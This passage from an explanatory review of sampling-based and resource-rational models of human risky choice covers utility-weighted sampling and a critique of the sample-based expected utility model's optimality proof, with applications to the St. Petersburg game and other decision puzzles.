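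The version in which students accepted a fee to risk losses is much harder to explain by sampling. Someone who imagined one play would find the fee large enough 63% of the time in the three-toss version and 88% of the time in the nine-toss version. Averaging a handful of plays would still make the fee seem large enough more often in the longer version. But the students turned down the longer versions more often, so the rare large losses must have influenced them more than plain sampling would predict. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might imagine high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

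### How many samples people draw

The clearest counts of samples come from experiments in which people draw real outcomes instead of imagining them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed participants two boxes on a screen, each containing a gamble. Each click on a box revealed one randomly drawn payoff, and participants could click as often as they liked before choosing a box for one final draw for money. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) reports that participants typically drew about seven times from each box. In later studies, people usually drew between 9 and 19 times across both boxes, except in one condition with payoffs about ten times as large, where they drew 33 times.

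Samples of this size work fairly well. In 1,000 randomly generated pairs of gambles, Hertwig and Pleskac found that picking the box with the higher average identified the better gamble about 60% of the time after one draw from each box, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 added only 2 percentage points. But small samples often miss rare outcomes. In half of the trials in one of the experiments, people never saw the rare outcome.

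Hertwig and Pleskac also suggest that people may stop early because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between options, which makes choosing feel easier. For example, one pair of gambles offered a 10% chance of $32 or a sure $3, so their expected values differed by only 20 cents. After seven draws from the risky box, a person has a 48% chance of having seen only zeros, in which case the sure $3 looks better by $3. Someone who stops for this reason is responding to an exaggerated difference, not correctly judging that more accuracy wouldn't be worth the time.

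These experiments do not show how many outcomes people imagine when they have nothing to click on, and the evidence on that is less direct. Vul and colleagues point to studies of repeated guessing, in which a person's second guess resembles the first less after a delay. People with poorer working memory also give less similar guesses, as you would expect if a good memory lets people reuse their earlier samples. But a person who knew only two baking times for cakes would also give answers that look like small samples. Vul and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they asked people to make several guesses at the prices of products such as diamond rings. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, either because people reused their samples or because they had narrow, mistaken ideas of what the products cost.

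Vul and colleagues also looked at experiments on probability matching, the habit of choosing each option about as often as it pays off. If one lever pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, people tend to choose the first about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 58% of trials. Choosing it every time would make them right on 70%. Deciding each trial from a single sample would produce this habit, but so would looking for patterns in the sequence. Across 25 studies, they found that people behaved as if they drew more samples when doing so could earn them more money (a correlation of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81). That supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the stakes, but the studies differed in many other ways.

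In *What's in a sample?*, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024) showed people 4, 6, 16 or 24 numbers in sequence, asked them to estimate the average of the distribution the numbers came from, and let them bet on their own accuracy. The estimates were imprecise, especially when the numbers were widely spread, and people took this into account when betting. If people average badly, extra samples are worth less than in Vul and colleagues' calculation, which strengthens the case for stopping early. The effect of spread also suggests that people would find the widely spread payoffs of the St. Petersburg game especially hard to average.

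Cao and Scheibehenne (2025), in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, tested whether people look at outcomes in proportion to their probability. They showed participants a chart of one-star to five-star ratings for a product. Clicking on a star level revealed the score of one review at that level, and participants had 10 or 20 clicks to estimate the average score. They used 11% or 12% of their clicks on a star level that made up only 1% of the ratings. The design partly explains the size of this bias, because one click out of ten is already 10%, and looking once at every level is a reasonable way to learn what scores it contains. Participants partly corrected for the uneven search, but their estimates were still about 9% off on average. Choosing where to look also differs from having an outcome come to mind at random, so the result is at most a hint that imagined samples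 are lopsided too.

### Choosing the costs after the fact

The main methodological complaint about resource-rational analysis is that it gives theorists too much freedom. When a model's predictions fail, the standard next step is to revise the assumptions about what the mind can do and what resources each operation uses, then derive a new procedure. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that theorists use limits on time to explain decisions, limits on storage to explain memory and limits on effort to explain language, with nothing to restrict what counts as a constraint. They would prefer to explain all three with a single limit on the amount of information a mind can carry.

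Lieder and Griffiths had conceded much of this in the article, calling the revision step "a double-edged sword". They recommend measuring costs independently where possible. Otherwise, they would judge a model by how well it predicts findings other than the ones its author used to set the costs.

In the one-sample argument, the best number of samples depends on how long an action takes relative to a sample and on the penalty for mistakes. Vul and colleagues speculate that a typical laboratory action takes about ten times as long as a sample, but Hayden and Platt's real-money bidders had no time limit. If answering took a minute and imagining a play took a second, the best number under the formula for two-way choices would be three if mistakes carried no penalty and seven if they carried a heavy one. If answering took only two seconds and mistakes carried no penalty, the best number would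 be zero. A theorist who can choose the ratio and the penalty after seeing the bids can therefore justify almost any small number. Vul and colleagues also assume independent samples from the correct distribution, and a mind that used MCMC might need many steps of its random walk to produce one.

Finding the best procedure also takes effort. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, also commenting on the article, argue that a serious version of the theory has to assume that people trade effort against accuracy optimally, which they think is plainly false. Lieder and Griffiths reply that nobody could meet this standard, because finding the best way to decide is even harder than making the best decision. They expect people to use rough rules to choose a procedure, and to think sometimes too little and sometimes too much. They judge a procedure by how well it does on average, over all the situations for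 which evolution and learning have prepared a person.

This is a fair answer to a list of isolated errors, but it makes the theory hard to test on the St. Petersburg game. Most people encounter the game once, if ever, and nothing in human evolution resembles it. A defender can say only that people value the game with a method that works well elsewhere, which leaves open whether it suits this game.

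Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell raise a different difficulty, which is that people decide for themselves what problem they are solving, whereas a cash register has a fixed job. One person might treat the game as a question about averages, while another just wants to avoid losing money. The comments in Hayden and Platt's survey suggest that bidders did differ in this way. Lieder and Griffiths answer that the ability to see a problem in different ways is itself a mental resource, and that they could analyse its use by the same method. They may be right, but until someone does that analysis, a modeller has to guess which problem each bidder was solving.

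Lieder and Griffiths also say that they assume people use their resources well because this narrows the search for models, not because they want to prove that people are rational. They accept that a successful model doesn't prove the assumption true. Studies that measure how well people do have had mixed results. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In some simple perceptual tasks, people gather so much evidence that they earn less than they could, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they stopped after one sample.

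## Why extreme outcomes might be sampled more often

Vul and colleagues suggested that people might make up for small samples by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) worked out how much more often people should imagine these outcomes to get good estimates from a limited number of samples. They call the resulting model utility-weighted sampling.

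### Importance sampling

The model adapts a statistical method called importance sampling, which draws outcomes from a distribution other than the true one and then corrects for the difference. A bet that wins $1 with probability 99% and loses $1,000 with probability 1% has an expected value of −$9.01, so someone who cares about the average should refuse it. But ten samples drawn at the true odds contain no loss 90% of the time, which makes the bet look like a sure gain of $1.

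Someone could instead imagine the win and the loss equally often:

1. Choose the odds *q* of imagining each outcome, here 0.5 for both.
2. Draw *s* outcomes at those odds.
3. Give each one the weight *w* = *p*/*q*, its true probability divided by the odds of imagining it. A win gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a loss gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.
4. Multiply each utility by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.

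The estimate is therefore

[*w*₁*u*(*o*₁) + … + *w*ₛ*u*(*o*ₛ)] / [*w*₁ + … + *w*ₛ]

Statisticians call this estimator self-normalised because of the final division. One win and one loss give (1.98 − 20)/2 = −$9.01, which is exactly right. But two wins give $1 and two losses give −$1,000, because the weights cancel when all the samples are the same.

| Samples | Odds used | Chance of missing the loss | Average estimate | Root-mean-squared error |
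|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | True | 98% | −$9 | $70 |
| 2 | Even | 25% | −$254 | $496 |
| 10 | True | 90% | −$9 | $31 |
| 10 | Even | 0.1% | −$13 | $33 |
| 20 | True | 82% | −$9 | $22 |
| 20 | Even | Under 0.001% | −$10 | $6 |

Estimates from sampling at the true odds are unbiased (right on average) but vary a great deal. Sampling at even odds makes the bet look worse than it is. This bias shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows, and from eleven samples onwards the lower variance outweighs it.

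With fewer samples, the even-odds estimate is less accurate but still leads to better decisions about this bet. After two samples, someone sampling at even odds refuses the bet 75% of the time, compared with 2% for someone sampling at the true odds. This extra caution can also be a mistake. If the rare loss were only $50, the bet would be worth taking, but someone sampling at even odds would still refuse it a quarter of the time.

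### The best odds for imagining each outcome

Lieder and colleagues looked for the odds that make the variance as small as possible. For a large number of samples, the variance is approximately

(1/*s*) × the sum over all outcomes of *p*²(*u* − E[*u*])²/*q*

where E[*u*] is the expected utility. Write *c* for *p* × |*u* − E[*u*]|, so that each outcome contributes *c*²/*q*. Moving a little sampling probability from one outcome to another reduces the total whenever the second has a higher ratio of *c* to *q*. No further improvement is possible once the ratio is the same for every outcome, so the best odds are

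*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − E[*u*]|

People should imagine each outcome with a frequency proportional to its probability multiplied by its distance from the average. In the example, this product, *c*, is 0.99 × 10.01 for the win and 0.01 × 990.99 for the loss. Both come to 9.91, so people should imagine the win and the loss equally often, as they should for the outcomes of any two-outcome bet.

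The derivation ignores bias because squared bias shrinks with the square of the number of samples, while variance shrinks only in proportion to the number. This is reasonable for many samples, but the theory is about people who take few. In Lieder and colleagues' Russian roulette example, survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of minus 1 billion. A single weighted sample is almost certain to be death, which is enough to refuse the game, whereas someone sampling by the true odds needs 51 samples to refuse it 99.99% of the time. But the weighted sampler almost always values the game at minus 1 billion, while the expected utility is about minus 167 million. The weighted estimate's typical error is more than twice that of a single ordinary sample. Lieder and colleagues accept the exaggeration because it leads to the right decision. Nobandegani and colleagues' *Over-representation of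 Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018) lets the sampling odds depend on the number of samples.

### How people could follow the rule without knowing the average

The rule as stated is circular because it uses the expected utility that the samples are supposed to estimate. Lieder and colleagues therefore replace the expected utility with the average utility of past outcomes in similar situations, or with zero when a person has no relevant experience.

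They also describe how memory could learn to follow the rule. Each time an outcome occurs, its link to the chosen action grows stronger in proportion to |*u* − *ū*|, the size of the surprise, where *ū* is a running average of past rewards. An outcome with probability *p* gets this boost in a fraction *p* of trials, so the strength of its link becomes proportional to *p* × |*u* − *ū*|. If people recall outcomes in proportion to these strengths, they are sampling by the rule. Lieder and colleagues imagine a gambler who has lost $1 1,345 times and won $1,000 once. By this rule, the single win comes to mind about as often as all the losses put together.

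The correction is also easy to apply, because *p* cancels out of *p*/*q* and leaves a weight of 1/|*u* − *ū*|. In a choice between two options, Lieder and colleagues apply the rule to the difference in utility between them, and the procedure reduces to counting how often each option comes out ahead. Suppose someone can have $1 for sure or a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. Compared with taking the sure dollar, winning leaves them $98 better off and losing leaves them $2 worse off, so the rule gives odds of 9.8 to 1.8 and they imagine winning 84% of the time. If they imagine two outcomes and pick the option that comes out ahead more often, they choose the gamble 84% of the time. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth $9 on average.

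This resolves the circularity for situations people have met many times, but it helps less with the St. Petersburg game, which hardly anyone has played.

### Evidence that extreme outcomes come to mind more easily

Lieder and colleagues first tested whether people overestimate how often extreme events happen. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015 and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks and found a rank correlation of 0.46 between extremity and relative overestimation. Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving house by 52%. *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2014) reported an earlier version of the experiment, in which the correlation was 0.53 and participants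 overestimated murder by a factor of 972.

These figures are weak evidence because the extreme events were also rare (extremity and frequency had a correlation of −0.67). A small absolute error about a rare event is a large relative one. In the earlier version, people answered in numbers per 1,000 adults, so even an answer of 1, the smallest whole number above zero, was about twenty times the American murder rate. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they need other evidence to separate the effects of extremity and rarity.

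Better evidence comes from experiments in which extreme and moderate outcomes are equally common. In *Remembering the best and worst of times* (2013), Madan, Ludvig and Spetch had people choose repeatedly between doors. One door always paid 20 points, and another paid 40 or nothing with equal chances. Two other doors took points away on the same terms. When asked afterwards what each risky door brought to mind, most people named the 40-point gain or loss before the zero. People also chose the risky door more often for gains (45%) than for losses (35%). When 40 points were added to every outcome, they chose it 55% of the time in the better pair of doors and 14% in the worse pair. In gambles like these, prospect theory's weights depend only on probability, so two 50% chances must get the same weight.

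This bias towards the best and worst outcomes is well established. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) found it in all three groups of an experiment with 192 students, who gambled 18 to 25 percentage points more often on the better pair of doors than on the worse pair. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* (Guo, Simonsen and colleagues) found that it lasted for at least a week among 277 people. But the bias seems to depend on learning from experience. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011), participants who learned about gambles from experience also saw the same gambles described in words and pictures, and with the descriptions they gambled more on losses than on gains.

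### How well the model predicts choices

Lieder and colleagues also compared their model with others, using data from a forecasting tournament at the Technion in Israel. They fitted their model to one set of gambles and used it to predict how often people would take the risky option in 60 others.

| Gambles | Model | Correlation with people's choices | Mean-squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described | Utility-weighted sampling | 0.88 | 0.027 |
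| Described | Cumulative prospect theory | 0.86 | 0.084 |
| Described | Prospect theory with added randomness | 0.92 | 0.012 |
| Experienced | Utility-weighted sampling with learning | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Experienced | Best model in the competition | 0.89 | 0.007 |

The model does well without being the best. Its advantage is that it covers described gambles, experienced gambles and memory with one idea.

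The model also reproduces the Allais paradox, in which people's preferences reverse when the same 66% chance of a prize is removed from both options. Most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. Without the shared 66% chance of $2,400, the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. In the first choice, the model exaggerates the 1% chance of winning nothing. But it predicts that the share choosing the $2,500 option rises only from 44% to 50%, and real preferences shift far more.

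The sampling rule alone does not explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. When people choose between a two-outcome gamble and its expected value, the rule implies that they imagine winning and losing equally often, so they have no preference. Lieder and colleagues reproduce the pattern by adding random noise to the utilities, which often reverses the sign of a small difference but almost never that of a large one. As a result, the model predicts that people will become more inconsistent the longer they think, and checking this prediction would be a good test of the model.

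The model has a lot of freedom to fit the data. The best-fitting number of samples ranged from 1 to 10 depending on the data. One fit treated 64% of choices as random. Another assumed that participants initially expected 560 points per choice, although no door ever paid more than 40. Lieder and colleagues accept that, without separate measurements of how long a sample takes, they have shown only that the biases could be a rational use of limited time.

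### When rare outcomes are also extreme

The main difficulty for the theory is that people often give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn about them from experience. The model's explanation is that people either never saw the rare outcome or have forgotten it. The difference between the model's predictions for described and experienced gambles had the right sign in 95% of the tournament's test problems. However, the learning model fitted the experienced gambles best with no forgetting, which leaves only the explanation that people never saw the rare outcome.

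Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested rarity and extremity together. They randomly assigned 250 students to two groups, and excluded nine for poor performance on check questions. The rare outcome of each gamble was also the best or worst in the experiment for one group, and was zero for the other. The sure alternative always equalled the gamble's expected value, and students saw the outcomes of both options after every choice.

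| Gamble | Sure alternative | Rare outcome | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% 0, 10% +40 | +4 | Good and extreme | 24% |
| 90% 0, 10% −40 | −4 | Bad and extreme | 79% |
| 90% +40, 10% 0 | +36 | Bad, not extreme | 91% |
| 90% −40, 10% 0 | −36 | Good, not extreme | 7% |

Students in both groups chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it should, though less so when it was extreme. Compared with a rare outcome of zero, a rare extreme outcome changed the share of gambles by 12 percentage points when it was bad and by 18 when it was good. Mason and colleagues conclude that the two biases add together and that rarity has the larger effect. They reproduced the pattern by assuming that people draw three past outcomes at random, with a 5% boost for extreme ones.

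Utility-weighted sampling in its simplest form predicts almost the opposite for the first two gambles. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the session, so the average outcome was about zero, and by the rule students should hardly ever have thought of a zero. They should have thought of the rare 40 nearly every time, and so taken the gamble for gains and refused it for losses. Noise would weaken this prediction, but the theory can't explain the students' choices by supposing they had missed the rare outcomes, because they had seen them many times.

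### Does distance from the average matter?

Holwerda and Newell (2020), in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, tested the rule's claim that an outcome's distance from the average matters. They offered 210 students a choice between a sure 50 points and an even chance of 10 or 90, and used other options to move the session's average closer to 10 or to 90. In the stronger version, the two averages were 40 points apart. If they were about 30 and 70, someone who recalled one outcome by the rule would think of the 90 three-quarters of the time when the average was 30 and one-quarter of the time when it was 70. The students' choices hardly differed, and any difference was in the opposite direction to the rule's prediction. The more distant outcome did come to mind first more often, which suggests that a bias in memory doesn't always affect choices.

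*Biased confabulation in risky choice* (Mason, Madan and colleagues, 2022) found that people were very poor at recalling the exact outcomes they had seen, and instead made up plausible ones that were biased towards the extremes. This suggests that people remember the gist of a gamble, whereas the learning model assumes that they retrieve particular outcomes.

In the 2026 experiments by Ludvig and colleagues, adding a door with very high and very low payoffs changed how people chose between the other doors only if it appeared early in the session. This is a further problem for Lieder and colleagues' model, which scales every outcome by the range of outcomes in the situation and gives the early range no extra importance.

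*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In two experiments with about fifty people each, participants read descriptions of two gambles, spent two minutes typing imagined results from each in turn (about 25 per gamble), and then chose between them. Rare outcomes appeared too often and common ones too seldom, but after controlling for probability, the researchers found no significant effect of an outcome's value on how often it appeared. The imagined results also slightly improved predictions of people's choices, from 67% correct to 72% in the first experiment.

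Spicer and colleagues conclude that their results don't support utility-weighted sampling, but they overstate how firmly the data exclude an effect of value. They write that an outcome would have to exceed £10,000 to raise its share of the imagined results by 1 percentage point. Their estimate for the first experiment, about 0.00009 per pound, implies that increase at about £115. At the upper end of the confidence interval, a £256 prize would gain nearly 8 percentage points, a large increase for an outcome with a true probability of 0.8%. They also point out that typing results for two minutes may differ from how people normally think, and participants in the second experiment made riskier choices after typing than before.

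### What this means for the St. Petersburg game

The game's largest prizes are both rare and extreme. If utility is money and zero stands in for the average, people following the rule would imagine every row of the table equally often, because each prize multiplied by its probability comes to 50 cents. This is impossible with infinitely many rows, but possible in Hayden and Platt's version that ends after 15 tails. In that version, someone who imagined one outcome and bid what it paid would typically bid $256. With four weighted samples and the proper correction, more than half of people would still bid over $10. The actual median bid was at most $2.

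The rule can be applied to the full game if utility is the logarithm of money, as Bernoulli proposed. For a player with no other wealth, the average utility is then that of $2, so the player would never imagine winning $2. Half of the imagined plays would pay $1 and the other half $4 or more. But $2 was a common bid in Hayden and Platt's survey, and far fewer than half of people bid more, so sampling at the true odds fits the bids better.

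The rule for choosing between two options also predicts choices poorly in Cox and colleagues' experiment with fixed prices. The prices were just below the expected values, so expected gains and losses nearly balanced. The rule predicts that people who imagine one outcome would accept the one-toss game 63% of the time and the nine-toss game 51% of the time, but actual acceptance fell much more steeply. In one of Spicer and colleagues' gambles, participants could play a shortened St. Petersburg game with prizes from £2 to £256 or take its expected value of £9. The rule predicts an even split, but only 27% chose the game in the first experiment. In the second, 33% chose it before imagining any results and 39% afterwards.

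The rule predicts choices better when players stand to lose money. For Cox and colleagues' reversed game, it predicts an even split at every length, which is closer to the students' choices than what ordinary sampling predicts. But acceptance fell as the game got longer, which the rule doesn't predict. People seem to give rare, large losses more weight than rare, large prizes, while the rule treats the two alike.

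Rarity outweighed extremity in Mason and colleagues' experiment, which would explain the low bids in the St. Petersburg game if the result applied there. It may not, because their students learned the odds by playing, while St. Petersburg bidders read a description, and people usually give rare outcomes too much weight in described gambles. Vanunu and Newell (2025), in *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, point to evidence that people prefer rewards whose rare outcomes are unusually low, whereas the rare outcomes in the St. Petersburg game are unusually high. They were disputing another group's finding of the opposite bias, so this is not settled either.

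Spicer and colleagues found that people imagined rare outcomes too often over two minutes, but the first result they typed for each gamble followed the true probabilities closely. If bidders in the St. Petersburg game stop after one or two imagined plays, they will mostly think of $1 and $2 and are unlikely to be influenced by the large prizes.

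## The sample-based expected utility model and its claim to be optimal

Utility-weighted sampling gives an outcome the same odds of being imagined whether a decision is hurried or leisurely, although its derivation assumes many samples. In *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira, Otto and Shultz tried to fix this. In their model, sample-based expected utility (SbEU), the odds depend on how many samples a person expects to have time for. They claim these odds are rational for small numbers of samples as well as large ones. Their later account of the St. Petersburg game relies on this claim, because each simulated player values the game from one imagined outcome.

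### The formula

Let *d*(*o*) = |*u*(*o*) − E[*u*]| be the distance between the utility of an outcome *o* and the gamble's expected utility. The odds of imagining that outcome are

*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × *d*(*o*) × √(1 + 1/(*d*(*o*) × √*s*))

Here *p*(*o*) is the outcome's true probability, *s* is the number of samples the person expects to draw, and ∝ means the odds are scaled to add up to 1. The person then weights and averages the imagined outcomes as in utility-weighted sampling.

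Without the square-root factor, this is the rule for utility-weighted sampling. As *s* grows, the factor approaches 1 for every outcome and the two models converge. When *s* is small, the factor is largest for outcomes close to the average, so SbEU gives these outcomes a somewhat larger share of the samples than utility-weighted sampling does.

How much larger depends on the units of utility. The bet from the previous section has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. A person using utility-weighted sampling imagines the win half the time. The table gives the figures for SbEU if utility equals money.

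| Samples expected | Wins imagined, utility counted in dollars | Wins imagined, utility counted in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 88% |
| 100 | 50% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 51% |

Counting in thousands of dollars has the same effect as dividing the number of samples by a million. This is a serious flaw in a theory of rational choice, because expected utility theory treats the unit of utility as arbitrary. The derivation gives no reason to prefer one unit over another, though one could choose a unit on psychological grounds, such as the smallest difference in utility a person can notice.

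### The derivation

The proof in the appendix of *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* has four steps. They use three sums over all outcomes:

*V* = sum of *p*²*d*²/*q*

*B* = sum of *p*²(E[*u*] − *u*)/*q*

*A* = sum of *p*²*d*/*q*

1. Approximate the variance of the estimate by *V*/*s* and its bias by *B*/*s*. The mean-squared error is then about *V*/*s* + *B*²/*s*².
2. Assume that *V*/*s* is no larger than (*V*/√*s*)², and replace the one with the other.
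3. Replace *B* with *A*, which is at least as large because it ignores the signs of the differences. The error is then at most (*V*/√*s* + *A*/*s*)².
4. Find the odds that make *V*/√*s* + *A*/*s* as small as possible. The argument that produced utility-weighted sampling applies again and gives *q* ∝ *p* × √(*d*²/√*s* + *d*/*s*), which is the SbEU formula multiplied by a constant.

The odds therefore minimise an upper bound on the approximate error, but they need not minimise the error itself. The paper's main text nevertheless presents them as doing so.

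The assumption in step 2, which the proof calls a mild technical condition, amounts to requiring that *V* be at least 1. Whether it holds again depends on the units. For a coin flip that pays $1 or nothing, the best odds make *V* equal to 0.25 if utility is counted in dollars and 2,500 if it is counted in cents. Step 3 then adds *V*, which is in squared units of utility, to *A*, which is in plain units. This is why the finished formula gives different odds in dollars and in thousands of dollars.

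### What happens with one sample

We can check the claim of optimality directly when *s* = 1, because the exact error is easy to work out. The weight cancels, so the estimate is just the utility of the imagined outcome. The mean-squared error is

sum of *q*(*o*) × *d*(*o*)²

With one sample, the error is smallest when the person always imagines the outcome whose utility is closest to the expected utility. SbEU instead multiplies each outcome's true probability by a factor that rises with the distance of its utility from the expected utility, which shifts samples toward more distant outcomes. With one sample, it is therefore never more accurate than sampling at the true probabilities, and it is less accurate whenever some outcomes are further from the expected utility than others.

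| Way of imagining one outcome of the bet | Root-mean-squared error | Chance of refusing the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Always the win | $10 | 0% |
| True odds | $100 | 1% |
| SbEU, utility in dollars | $692 | 49% |
| Utility-weighted sampling | $701 | 50% |

The problem is in the first step of the proof, where the approximations assume that the average weight is close to 1, as it will be after many draws. But a single weight in this bet is either 1.93 or 0.02. For SbEU's odds, the approximate formula gives a typical error of $27, when the true figure is $692. That is above even the supposed ceiling from step 3, which is $412. The approximation is still poor with ten samples at even odds, where it gives $7 and the true figure is $33.

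A defender could object that the sampler with the smallest error is absurd. Someone who always imagines the win accepts a bet that loses $9 on average, while someone following SbEU refuses it about half the time. That is a good reason not to judge a single sample by mean-squared error. But then the model needs a different proof, one that specifies which gambles people face and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the previous section's example, the extra caution leads to the wrong decision.

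The defender might also point out, correctly, that nobody can pick the outcome nearest the expected utility without already knowing the expected utility. But the SbEU formula contains the same unknown quantity. Like Lieder and colleagues, the modellers apply their formula to differences in utility and set the average to zero. A person could use the same zero to find the nearest outcome.

Saying that the approximations are meant for larger samples might help, but once they become accurate, SbEU is usually almost identical to utility-weighted sampling. The model's new contribution concerns small samples, where its derivation is least reliable. The formula could still describe how people think, but that has to be tested against their choices.

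### The fourfold pattern

The model's main success is reproducing the fourfold pattern of risk preferences, in which people tend to gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses, and to play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. Each simulated person drew two samples and chose between a gamble and its expected value. A gain of *x* dollars had utility *x* to the power 0.85, and a loss of *x* dollars had utility minus *x* to the power 0.95. With the same utilities, utility-weighted sampling produced the pattern only when Lieder and colleagues' noise was added.

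It is possible to see why by working through a prize or loss of $100.

| Samples | 10% chance to win | 90% chance to win | 10% chance to lose | 90% chance to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 48% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 29% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 46% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 | 52% | 27% | 37% | 70% |

*Share of people who SbEU predicts will take the gamble instead of its expected value.*

With two samples, a person imagines one win and one failure to win about half the time. In utility-weighted sampling, these two outcomes exactly cancel after weighting, but in SbEU the one whose utility differs more from that of the sure payment comes out slightly ahead. For a 10% chance of $100, winning is 43 units of utility better than the sure $10 and not winning is 7 units worse, so the person chooses the gamble. For a 90% chance, not winning makes the larger difference, so the person chooses the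 sure $90.

With three samples there are no ties and the majority decides, so the fourfold pattern disappears, but it returns with four. SbEU therefore produces the pattern for small even numbers of samples and not for odd ones. Nobody has proposed that people's attitudes to risk alternate in this way, and the pattern would be much weaker in a population where some people draw two samples and others three.

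The same tie-breaking rule explains a second fourfold pattern, which depends on the size of the stakes. Many people would take a sure $1 million over a 10% chance of $10 million, but would gamble at the same odds for small sums. The model here uses a logarithmic utility function that other researchers had fitted to earlier data. On that function, going from nothing to $1 million is worth 324 units and going from $1 million to $10 million is worth only 72, so ties favour the sure million. With $1 and $10, the figures are about 1 and 8, so ties favour the gamble.

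*On Robustness*, by Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, also counts it in the model's favour that people needn't know how many samples they will get. In its simulations, people chose their odds expecting one, two or 100 million samples and then drew two, and the fourfold patterns appeared every time. Tie-breaking accounts for this too, since the larger difference wins whatever number the person expected. But the margin can be tiny. For the 10% chance of $100, the two sides of the tie differ by about 4% if the person expects two samples and by 6 parts in a million if the person expects 100 million. A brain with any noise in its arithmetic could not use a margin that small, so the result shows robustness only for a mind that calculates perfectly.

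### Other choices explained after the fact

The modellers have since applied SbEU to many other findings, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet many people cooperate.

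Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, treat each move as a gamble in which the other player cooperates half the time. With one sample, SbEU predicts 21% cooperation in this version, and less as people draw more samples. Across eleven games from an earlier experiment, predicted and actual cooperation rates correlated at 0.99. The predicted rates matched the actual ones much less well in absolute terms, since the model's all lay between 0 and 30% and people's between 20% and 70%.

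The model produces this cooperation because it draws the other player's move separately for each option. A person can therefore compare the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection, which is the only comparison that favours cooperation. A person who compared both options against the same imagined move would always defect, even with a single sample. Drawing the moves separately adds error without saving effort, so it is hard to accept that this cooperation is the best use of limited resources.

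The pairing may still capture how some people think. In a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 37% of people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, but only 3% cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, and 16% after learning that the other player had cooperated. For the study's payoffs, SbEU also predicts 37% cooperation when the move is unknown. It predicts no cooperation when the move is known, so it doesn't account for the 16% who cooperated after learning that the other player had.

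Another application concerns stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. Consider these two:

- 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
- 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

The first dominates the second, but people often choose the second. *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of Violation of Stochastic Dominance* (Xia, Nobandegani and colleagues, 2022) simulated experiments Michael Birnbaum published in 2005. The correlations between predicted and actual choices ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. The paper did not compare SbEU with the rival models Birnbaum had tested on the same data.

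Cao, Nobandegani and Shultz (2022), in *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Violation of Cumulative Independence*, reached a correlation of 0.80 for cumulative independence, a related principle that requires preferences to stay the same under certain changes to the payoffs and probabilities that two gambles share. The model also does well on the Allais paradox. In *A Unified, Resource-Rational Account of the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Dubé (2021) predict that 74% of people will choose the $2,500 option without the shared 66% chance of $2,400, and 29% with it. The actual figures were 83% and 18%, much closer to SbEU's predictions than to those of utility-weighted sampling.

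In all these cases the data came before the modelling. To their credit, the modellers did not tune the utility function to each data set, but they did change other assumptions from one application to the next.

| Behaviour | Samples | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold patterns | 2 | Power utility, or logarithmic utility for the pattern that depends on stakes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | The other player cooperates half the time |
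| Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes | 2 | Losses count double |
| Stochastic dominance | 1 to 10, equally common | Half of people set aside each gamble's smallest payoff |
| Cumulative independence | 1 to 6, equally common | Everyone ignores outcomes that the gambles share; utility applies to the difference in money |

Each assumption is plausible, and some have precedents in prospect theory. But together they give the modellers many ways to fit the data well, especially because the predictions can change sharply when the number of samples goes from two to three.

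### Deciding under time pressure

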